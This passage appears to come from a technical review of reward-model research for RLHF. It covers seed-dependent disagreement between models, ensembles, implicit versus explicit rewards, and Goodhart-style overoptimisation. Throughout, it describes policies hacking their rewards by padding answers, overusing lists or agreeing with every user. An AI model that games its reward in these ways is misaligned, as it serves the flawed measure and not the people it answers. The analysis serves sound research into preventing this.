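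Other results in the same paper suggest that style could still explain much of the accuracy. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers using only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of", or five measures that included length and punctuation. These classifiers picked the right response 61% to 65% of the time, while the six reward models scored between 60% and 68% on the original wording. This shows that style contained usable cues, but the classifiers had the advantage of training on pairs from the benchmark, so the similar scores don't show that the reward models used the same cues. Human judges also rated the rejected responses somewhat lower for helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with about 4.9 for the chosen ones, so general quality may also explain some of the accuracy.

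The reward models' reported accuracies also differ between parts of the paper. One of the six has an accuracy of 62.0% before paraphrasing, but its results in the main table average 68.5% on what should be the same pairs. That unexplained difference is three times as large as the biggest effect of paraphrasing. A more direct test of the length shortcut would lengthen the rejected responses without improving them and count how often this changes which response each reward model scores higher.

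## Reward models that agree on test data and disagree elsewhere

If the more accurate response is also the longer one in every pair, a reward model that scores length and one that scores accuracy will do equally well on training and held-out pairs from the same source. They differ only on responses such as a short correct answer or a padded wrong one. The comparisons don't favour either model, so which one training produces may depend on details developers hardly think about, such as the random seed.

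Underspecification means that many models fit the training data and the held-out test equally well but behave differently elsewhere. This isn't overfitting in the strict sense, because none of them does worse on held-out data.

### Twenty-five reward models from the same comparisons

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models depend on the random seed used in training. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the seed, which set each copy's starting weights and the sample of text it saw. They then fine-tuned every copy five times on each task's preference data, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The tasks included Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues.

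The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on dialogues (standard deviation 0.6 points).

Eisenstein and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of n responses from a policy, and scored its pick with the other reward models. When the largest reward models picked from 64 summaries, they gave their own picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Reward models that started from the same pretrained copy gave those picks 2.63, and reward models from different copies gave them 2.35. The improvement over a random summary was therefore 89% as large when measured by another reward model from the same pretrained copy, and 76% as large when measured by one from a different copy. The table gives these percentages for all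 three reward model sizes, with 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses to choose from.

| Parameters | Summaries: same pretraining seed | Summaries: different pretraining seed | Dialogues: same pretraining seed | Dialogues: different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 94% | 80% | 92% | 78% |
| 770 million | 92% | 74% | 90% | 79% |
| 3 billion | 89% | 76% | 89% | 81% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds also have different fine-tuning seeds, so only the extra drop in agreement comes from pretraining. For the smallest models on summaries, changing the fine-tuning seed lowers agreement by 6 points, and changing the pretraining seed as well lowers it by another 14. For the largest models on dialogues, the fine-tuning seed accounts for a drop of 11 points and the pretraining seed for another 8. The pretraining seed has the larger effect in the other five cases,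 but only slightly for the larger models on dialogues and the largest on summaries.

These shares hardly depend on n. For the largest models on summaries, 76% of the improvement also appears under a reward model with a different pretraining seed, whether the choice is among 2 summaries or 64. This would be expected if the two models' scores followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.76. Such a correlation also implies that the models put a random pair of summaries in the same order 77% of the time, and the measured figure is 78%. Up to 64 samples, then, best-of-n selection is affected by the models' ordinary disagreement but doesn't seem to favor responses on which they disagree unusually strongly.

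Reinforcement learning makes the disagreement worse. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 training steps and compared how the reward models ranked them. The correlation between the rankings fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower between models with different pretraining seeds.

That fall is better evidence of underspecification than the equal accuracies are. Two models that are each right on 71% of held-out pairs could disagree on as many as 58% of them, if they made their mistakes on different pairs. Some of the disagreement over the policy's responses may therefore also exist on held-out pairs without showing up in the accuracies.

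### What averaging removes

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part that all the models share, with variance S, and an independent part with variance I. The average of M models then has an error variance of

S + I / M.

If S and I are both 1, the error variance is 2 for one model, 1.2 for five and 1.01 for a hundred, and adding more models can't bring it below 1.

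The correlations in the table give a rough estimate of how much seed-dependent variance an ensemble can remove. For the largest models on summaries, about 76% of the variance in scores is common to all 25 models, 13% depends on the pretrained copy, and 11% depends on the fine-tuning run. Averaging five fine-tuning runs of one copy reduces the 11% to about 2% but leaves the 13% unchanged, for a total of about 15%. Averaging reward models from five different copies reduces both parts, leaving about 5%. The common 76% includes both true quality and errors that all the models share, and agreement between the models can't distinguish the two.

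Eisenstein and colleagues tested both kinds of ensemble with best-of-n selection. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy.

| Task and size of each reward model | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
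| Dialogues, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogues, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped most, as the calculation predicts. But five models with 770 million parameters each did only about as well as a single model with 3 billion, so a developer might get the same benefit from one larger reward model instead of pretraining five.

The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test for the largest models with a different judge, the language model PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those comparisons. Single reward models were again significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Varying the pretraining seed gave a significant advantage on summaries but not on dialogues.

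Ensembles made a larger difference in reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty. On dialogues, with the smallest reward models, the judge gave the final policy an average score of −0.35 when a single model supplied the reward, 0.04 with an ensemble of five models fine-tuned with different seeds, and 1.22 with an ensemble of five models pretrained with different seeds.

In best-of-n selection, the mean of the five scores performed about as well as more cautious rules, such as taking the lowest score or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, and it was usually at or near the top. Using the lowest score also requires a correction, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a model adds a constant to every score for a prompt. If one model scores A and B at 6 and 5 while another scores them at 0 and 1, the lowest scores are 0 and 1, and the order depends only on the second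 model. Eisenstein and colleagues set the constant by adding a small multiple of (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² to the loss.

No rule for combining the models' scores helps with errors that most of the models share. In the dialogue data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so the comparisons gave little reason to favour lists. Yet reinforcement learning raised the share of lists to about 50% with three of the five reward models, and with their average. On summaries, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the output. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, every reward model led the policy towards short summaries with few numbers, and ensembles helped only a little.

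Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same way. They recommend methods that explicitly track distance from the training data, and cite Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian processes as an example.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that put several heads on one shared network, train several low-rank corrections to a shared network, or average the weights of different reward models. It cites a comparison in which the low-rank corrections resisted reward hacking better than the separate heads. That fits the calculation, since models that share more of the network are likely to share more of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that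 the low-rank and weight-averaging methods vary only the fine-tuning, so neither reduces the errors that come from pretraining.

### Looking for the fault in the hidden states

Another approach is to improve a single reward model by controlling what training does to its hidden states. For a pair with reward margin m and a linear head with weights w, gradient descent pushes the chosen response's hidden state in the direction

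σ(−m) × w,

and the rejected response's hidden state in the opposite direction. At the start w is random, so the first updates move both hidden states along a random direction. This can distort features that the network learned in pretraining. The head and the network adjust to each other on familiar responses, but on unfamiliar ones the damage may remain.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) addresses this by having the network keep predicting text while it learns to score responses. The network then needs its original output layer as well as the new head. A simple version of the combined loss is

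loss = (1 − α) × [−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))] + α × [−log π(chosen | prompt)],

where π is the probability that the network, using its original output layer, would write the chosen response. If training scrambles the hidden states, the network predicts text badly and the second term rises. For a response of 200 tokens that term can reach several hundred, while the first is usually below 1, so α has to be very small unless one averages the text loss over the tokens. If the diagnosis is right, the extra term should help little on pairs like the training data and more on unfamiliar responses.

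In May 2025, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, proposed a different diagnosis. A linear head's score is the product of three numbers:

score = (length of w) × (length of the hidden state) × (cosine of the angle between them).

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the length of the reward head's weight vector stayed near its starting value of 1, so the widening margins came from the hidden states, which moved further apart and varied more as training went on. If two responses' hidden states are at the same angle to that vector and one is twice as long, it gets twice the score. Hong and colleagues argue that excessive variation in hidden-state length is the main reason reward models fail on new data. They call this failure over-optimisation, although it can occur without training a policy.

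Their remedy adds a penalty on the average score of all the responses in a batch:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average score in the batch)².

The paper says that the penalty pulls each response's score towards zero in proportion to its size, but that doesn't follow from the formula. If a batch consists of scores of 10 and −10, the average is zero and the penalty has no effect on either. The paper gives the gradient of a different penalty, the average of the squared scores, which would pull both towards zero. Its measurements do show less variation in length with the penalty, but its mathematics doesn't explain why.

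To test the method, Hong and colleagues trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from 17 language models. An open reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the preferences they treated as true. The four test sets combined familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new language models. The penalised reward models agreed most closely with ArmoRM on all four sets, including the one most like the training data, and their lead over ordinary training grew with model size.

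Hong and colleagues also tried a loss that pushes scores further apart. It did consistently worse than ordinary training, as expected if widening scores are the problem. But dividing the margin by the combined size of the two scores, which removes the incentive to inflate them, did worse in every test. They conclude that the length of the hidden state carries useful information, so training should restrain it without removing it.

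They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a high-quality public dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that divides pairs by difficulty.

| Penalty strength λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
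| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The strongest penalty raises accuracy by 7.9 points on hard pairs, lowers it by 6.5 on easy ones and leaves overall accuracy unchanged. The ordinary reward model does slightly worse than chance on hard pairs, so some cue is probably misleading it there. The penalty may weaken its reliance on a cue that helps on easy pairs and hurts on hard ones. That could be a good trade, because the benchmark's developers found that accuracy on hard pairs correlated most strongly with the quality of the resulting policy, while accuracy on easy pairs barely correlated with it. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, since the ordinary reward model is a checkpoint released by another team.

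Policies trained on the two rewards differed mainly in length. With λ at 0.001, the policy's responses were 39% shorter than with the ordinary reward model. Its length-corrected win rate against a reference model was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary reward model's policy. Hong and colleagues describe this gain of 0.6 percentage points as a 7% increase, which is correct in relative terms.

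### A language model as its own reward model

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy itself supplies the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

This is an implicit reward model, whereas a network with a scoring head is an explicit one. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. With β at 0.03, an implicit reward margin of 1 means that training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 33 nats relative to the rejected one, or about 0.17 nats per token over 200 tokens.

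Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two kinds of reward model using language models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. In three settings they trained on one dataset of chat preferences and tested on five others. In a fourth they kept the prompts but took the responses from a new language model. In a fifth they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles.

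On held-out data from the training source, the explicit and implicit models did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On shifted data in the first three settings, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons. Across all five settings, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. This small but consistent disadvantage carried over to policies. After two further rounds of DPO with newly labelled responses, a policy won 13.9% of length-corrected comparisons with GPT-4 when an explicit reward model supplied the labels, and 11.1% when an implicit one did.

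An implicit reward model need not learn to write good responses in order to recognise them, contrary to the common explanation that its job is harder because it must learn both. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that an implicit model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the probability of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, which could turn a chance of one in a trillion into one in 45 million.

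They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it couldn't produce a single valid route.

Their own explanation is that implicit reward models depend too much on the exact tokens in a response. Suppose responses are one token long, training changes only the language model's output layer, and raters prefer "Yes" to "No". The output layer has a row of weights u for each token, and

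log π(Yes|x) − log π(No|x) = (u(Yes) − u(No)) · h(x),

where h(x) is the hidden state for the prompt. Training on this pair changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No", so the implicit reward margin between "Sure" and "Never" stays at zero. Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model in this setting never does better than chance on tokens it hasn't trained on. An explicit reward model reads the hidden state of the whole response, so it can rank "Sure" above "Never" if the two differ in the same way as "Yes" and "No".

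The effect can reverse with longer responses. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four phrases that expressed agreement with a statement over four that expressed disagreement. Both reached 100% accuracy on the original phrases. On paraphrases, the explicit model stayed at 100%, but the implicit model fell to 2%. In the implicit model, raising the probability of one wording had lowered the probability of other wordings with the same meaning.

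They then tested six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. For chat, they changed the wording through paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish. The new subjects were maths and code for models trained on chat, and chat and code for models trained on maths.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
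| UltraFeedback (chat) | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Changed wording (other maths problems) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | New subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The second maths row strongly supports the explanation, since the implicit model's accuracy drops almost to chance while the explicit model's doesn't drop at all. But the chat results don't match those of Lin and colleagues, who found that the two types were equally accurate on familiar data and that explicit models did better on shifted data. Razin and colleagues found that explicit models were 11 points ahead on familiar data and implicit models were 10 points ahead on new subjects.

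Dependence on tokens explains one of Lin and colleagues' results well. When a new language model answers the same prompts, the wording changes more than the standard of quality does, so the explicit reward model should do better. Their other test sets were mostly chat, web questions and summaries, which are closer to the training data than maths and code. An explicit model may therefore have an advantage when the wording changes, but not when the subject changes.

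The equal accuracy on familiar data is harder to explain. Razin and colleagues attribute the 11-point gap they found to new chat responses that resemble the training responses in content but are worded differently. By that reasoning, Lin and colleagues should have found a gap too, especially as they also used UltraFeedback. Tuning may be part of the reason they didn't, because Lin and colleagues chose separate settings for the two kinds of model and trained the implicit one for two epochs at a fifth of the other's learning rate. Paraphrasing the held-out responses on which their two models tied would test whether the implicit model depends more on tokens. If it does, its accuracy should fall further than the other model's.

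The explanation also does not predict that implicit models do better on maths and code after training on chat, a result that Razin and colleagues leave for future work.

### How far accuracy falls on new data

For explicit reward models, the measurements from 2025 range from a modest decline to complete failure. In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, ordinary reward models agreed with ArmoRM on about 85% of pairs when the prompts were new but the responses came from familiar language models. When the language models were new as well, agreement fell to about 79%. (They report these figures as Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, which fell from 0.705 to 0.587.)

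Razin and colleagues' chat models lost 9 points of accuracy when the wording changed and 13 on new subjects. The 9-point loss is much larger than the loss of 2 points or less that Ma and colleagues found when they paraphrased text, but two of the three rewrites Razin and colleagues used were translations. The maths models' accuracy fell from 97% on held-out data to 51% on chat and code.

Benchmark scores are harder to compare with held-out accuracy. On RewardBench 2, for example, most questions offer four responses, so random guessing is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs. If scores for good and bad responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, a reward model that orders 75% of pairs correctly will pick the best of four about 54% of the time. A drop from 75% on held-out pairs to 54% on RewardBench 2 could therefore come entirely from the number of options.

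*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 categories to develop written guidance for language models acting as judges, then tests the guidance on the other 1,263. Testing on separate cases guards against overfitting to particular cases, but both sets come from the same benchmark, so an improvement may not carry over to other prompts.

A higher benchmark score may not lead to a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. This suggests that some developers had improved their scores in ways that hurt the policy, since the correlation should have been near zero if the top models were simply too similar for the benchmark to separate.

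Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model in their own setup instead of using the published model. Since the same recipe can produce different reward models with different seeds, a developer who follows this advice should train more than one and compare the scores they give to the policy's own responses.

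## Whether overoptimisation is a form of overfitting

Overoptimisation looks just like overfitting on a graph. A score that developers can measure keeps improving, while what they care about improves, levels off and then declines. Researchers disagree about whether overoptimisation is actually a form of overfitting, and the answer affects the remedy. Collecting more comparisons from the same source, or training less on them, should reduce overfitting in the strict sense. Neither will help much if the reward model's errors are on responses that the source never produces.

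### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of the decline in 2022. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. They always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no random noise. They trained on 90,000 comparisons and kept 10,000 to measure held-out loss.

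Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. They found that the gain in average gold score over the starting policy follows

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d × (a − b × d),

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how soon the decline begins. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results with n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

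Take best-of-n selection with invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, and suppose the reward model's own score rises as 1.2 × d. (The measured scores rose roughly, but not exactly, in proportion to d.)

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | d | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
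| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The slope of the gold curve is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/2b, which is 2 here, with a height of a²/4b, or 1. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/2b, the position of the peak, as the maximum score.) Choosing from 60,000 responses instead of 147 takes about 400 times as much computation and reduces the gain by a third.

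For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, the peak is 1.01, at a KL divergence of 16.4 nats. That is about the same gain as in the best-of-n example, but at four times the KL divergence.

Larger reward models delay the decline. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for reward models of every size, while b fell smoothly as the models grew. If b falls from 0.25 to 0.20 in the example, the peak moves from 16.4 to 54.6 nats and its height rises from 1.01 to 1.48. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, although the larger one started better and gained less.

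With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. Training for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as training for one, with a held-out loss of 0.684 instead of 0.686. One epoch on 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score.

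Because a network supplies the labels, the experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want. One of the paper's sample questions asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 responses to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which counts as an improvement in this setup because its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

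### The case for a single phenomenon

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues note that overfitting can be seen as a special case of Goodhart's law. In overfitting, the measure is performance on a finite sample, and the aim is performance on new data.

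El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, put this into a simple formula,

M = G + error,

where G is the true value of an option and M is its measured value. In overfitting, the options are possible settings of a network's weights, M is performance on the training sample and G is performance on new data. The same formula fits overoptimisation if the options are responses, M is the reward model's score and G is true quality. In both cases, choosing the option with the highest M means choosing partly for value and partly for a lucky error.

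The effect of stricter selection depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half of all responses have a true quality of 1 and half have 0, and the error doesn't depend on quality. If p(x) is the probability density of an error of size x, the odds that a response with score M is good are p(M − 1) to p(M). The table gives the resulting probabilities for a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error with density e^(−x), and a power-law error whose density falls as 1/x⁴ for x above 1.

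| Score M | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 94% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normally distributed errors, large ones are so rare that a very high score almost guarantees quality. With exponential errors, selecting for higher scores eventually stops improving quality, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, an error of 100 is hardly less likely than an error of 99, so the highest scores mostly reflect error and stricter selection lowers quality. They call this the strong form.

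Even then, quality falls only to 50%, the level of a response chosen at random. When errors are independent of quality, selecting for a high score can't lower the average quality. A policy that ends up worse than the one it started from must therefore be exploiting errors that favour bad responses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the harm can be unlimited if extremely large errors become more common as quality gets worse, even when the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality.

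People who treat overoptimisation and overfitting as one problem can also point out that the two have similar remedies. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning worked like early stopping. It ended the run at a lower KL but didn't change the gold score that the policy reached at any given KL, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Early stopping and simpler models are standard defences against overfitting, so a simpler reward model might also be harder to exploit. But simplicity doesn't help when the simplest rule that fits the comparisons is a bad one, such as "longer is better" in a dataset where longer answers usually win.

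A shared law also doesn't make overoptimisation a form of overfitting. Errors from sampling shrink as the sample grows, but some of a reward model's errors may not. Gao and colleagues separate the two with a classification of Goodhart effects by Manheim and Garrabrant. The kind closest to overfitting is regression to the mean. If true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then

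expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

With variances of 1 and 0.5, a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2. Expected quality rises more slowly than the score, but it still rises, so this effect can't produce a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and hence most of b, to responses unlike those in the training data, such as answers longer than any the reward model has seen. They inferred this from the shape of the curves and didn't test it directly.

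### The case for two separate problems

One participant in the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argues that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. In this view, small errors throughout a reward model do little harm, and the serious problems come from large errors in regions with too few data points.

The other participant objects that not all overoptimisation comes from unfamiliar responses. He once set himself a target of pages to read per day and began choosing lighter books. He had read light books before, and page count had always been a poor measure of what he wanted. The reward model in the earlier example, which accurately learned its raters' taste for confident answers, fails in the same way.

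He also suggests that enough examples might define a concept in every way that matters, even if it stays vague in other ways. Whether this is true of reward models depends partly on where the examples come from.

A held-out test will usually miss errors on responses that are rare in the data. Suppose a developer has 10,000 held-out comparisons of responses from the starting policy, or 20,000 responses in all. Best-of-60,000 selection picks responses that score in roughly the top 1 in 60,000. The expected number of such responses in the test set is one third. Their scores could be badly wrong without visibly changing the held-out loss, as with the rare pair in the three-option example.

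However, best-of-n selects only from responses sampled from the starting policy, so a large enough sample from that policy would eventually reveal the errors. Reinforcement learning can produce text that the starting policy would practically never generate. No realistic number of comparisons from the original source would cover that text, and a linear head may give it a score far above any in the training data.

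Some researchers treat "reward model hacking" as a separate problem that would remain even if human judgements were perfect, because the policy is optimised for predicted scores rather than for the judgements themselves. Similarly, searching for the image that a classifier scores most strongly as a dog produces a strange pattern, not a dog. In ordinary overfitting, the test examples are chosen independently of the model's mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

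The usual reply is that raters can label the policy's new outputs and developers can retrain the reward model on them. Christiano and colleagues built their 2017 method around this cycle. It works if a bad output does little harm before someone labels it. But a capable policy might plan a harmful course of action without having tried it, and the correction would then come too late. This objection concerns the harm done by the first mistake, so it applies much less to a chatbot's padded answers than to an agent that can act in the world.

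Whether a hack resembles overfitting also depends on what the policy learns. A complex hack is a peculiar sequence of actions that happens to score well, such as an odd set of moves in one Atari game. It resembles overfitting because it depends on accidental details and tends to fail when they change. A simple hack is a general strategy that maximises the reward. For instance, a policy that learns to agree with every user may also score well on new prompts, in which case it has generalised well to the wrong goal.

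Testing the policy on new prompts can help distinguish overfitting to the training prompts from a faulty reward. If the policy's reward falls sharply on the new prompts, it has overfitted. If its reward stays high but people dislike the answers, the reward is faulty.

### More comparisons or fresher ones

More data reduces overoptimisation, which supports the view that sampling error contributes to it. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data. If that held generally, a held-out test would be a good guide to overoptimisation. But in Zhu and colleagues' experiment on Reddit summaries, the two kinds of reward model differed much less in test accuracy than the policies trained on them differed in true reward.

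More data from the same source also covers rare responses better. A set of 2,000 comparisons contains about 4 responses from the top 0.1%, while a set of 90,000 contains about 180. The improvement could come from this better coverage or from a better estimate of common features, and Gao and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two.

Fresh comparisons of the policy's own outputs improve coverage where the policy has gone. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect. If developers divide a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one, the final gold score should rise by

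b × d × log k.

In the reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 4.06 from 1.01 to 2.42. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also predicts that fresh labels do not reduce the part of the shortfall captured by a, including regression to the mean.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated labelling. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against 70-million-parameter reward models, using labels from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In each of four rounds, they collected the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. In the main comparison, they restarted the policy from its original weights each round.

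In the first round, the gold score fell sharply below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth round it stayed positive, even when the reward model trained only on that round's comparisons. This reward model had no more data than the first one, so the improvement must have come from the distribution of the comparisons. This is good evidence that distribution shift is a cause of the decline, and it fits poorly with a purely statistical account in which only the number of comparisons matters.

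The reward model trained on comparisons from all the rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. It was trained on fresher data, and up to four times as much. Wolf and colleagues didn't compare it with a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, so their results don't show whether fresh comparisons help more than the same number of extra ones from that policy.

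Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds, and most methods gained little after the third. Continuing from the previous round's policy instead of restarting was risky, because policies that had already overoptimised often failed to recover even with a better reward model. Gao and colleagues' calculation, in which each round starts where the last one ended, does not account for this failure to recover.

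### How large the errors get

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty can protect a policy from errors in its reward. The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

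Suppose that under the starting policy the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A score above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. If a new policy produces such responses once in a thousand tries and otherwise behaves like the old one, its average score rises by at least about 1. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about

0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.000000001) − 0.001 = 0.013 nats.

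If the policy instead produces scores above a million once in a million tries, its average reward rises by at least as much, and the KL divergence drops to about 0.00003 nats. A policy can therefore get a high average reward while almost never behaving differently, and its true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the scores had an exponential tail, the KL divergence for the policy that aims for scores above 1,000 would be about 1 nat, and if they had a standard normal tail, it would be about 500 nats.

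They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without bound as developers relax the KL penalty. In that case, overoptimisation shouldn't happen.

To see which case applies, they scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed in two of the three tests, and the result for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would score highly. The best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

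Since reward models do get overoptimised, Kwa and colleagues conclude that error and quality probably depend on each other. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is not biased. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a variance of 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with lucky errors, and however strict the selection, average quality approaches a fixed limit instead of growing. (They give the limit as 0, but it works out to 1, because the best of the middling responses need the least luck.)

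This counts against treating overoptimisation as only the selection of independent noise. Sampling variance could still play a part, because a reward model's estimates are least reliable for unusual responses, which may also tend to be worse. The measurements also concern the distribution of scores, not errors, and 16,000 responses reveal little about the rare text that reinforcement learning can find. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a better search might uncover heavy tails, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had them.

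### Decline without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in DPO, which trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require a policy to search for errors in a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each method, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

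In most settings, win rates rose and then fell as the constraint weakened. The smallest models' win rates fell almost immediately, while those of the largest models trained with IPO fell little or not at all. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form they had found for best-of-n. The good fit is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism.

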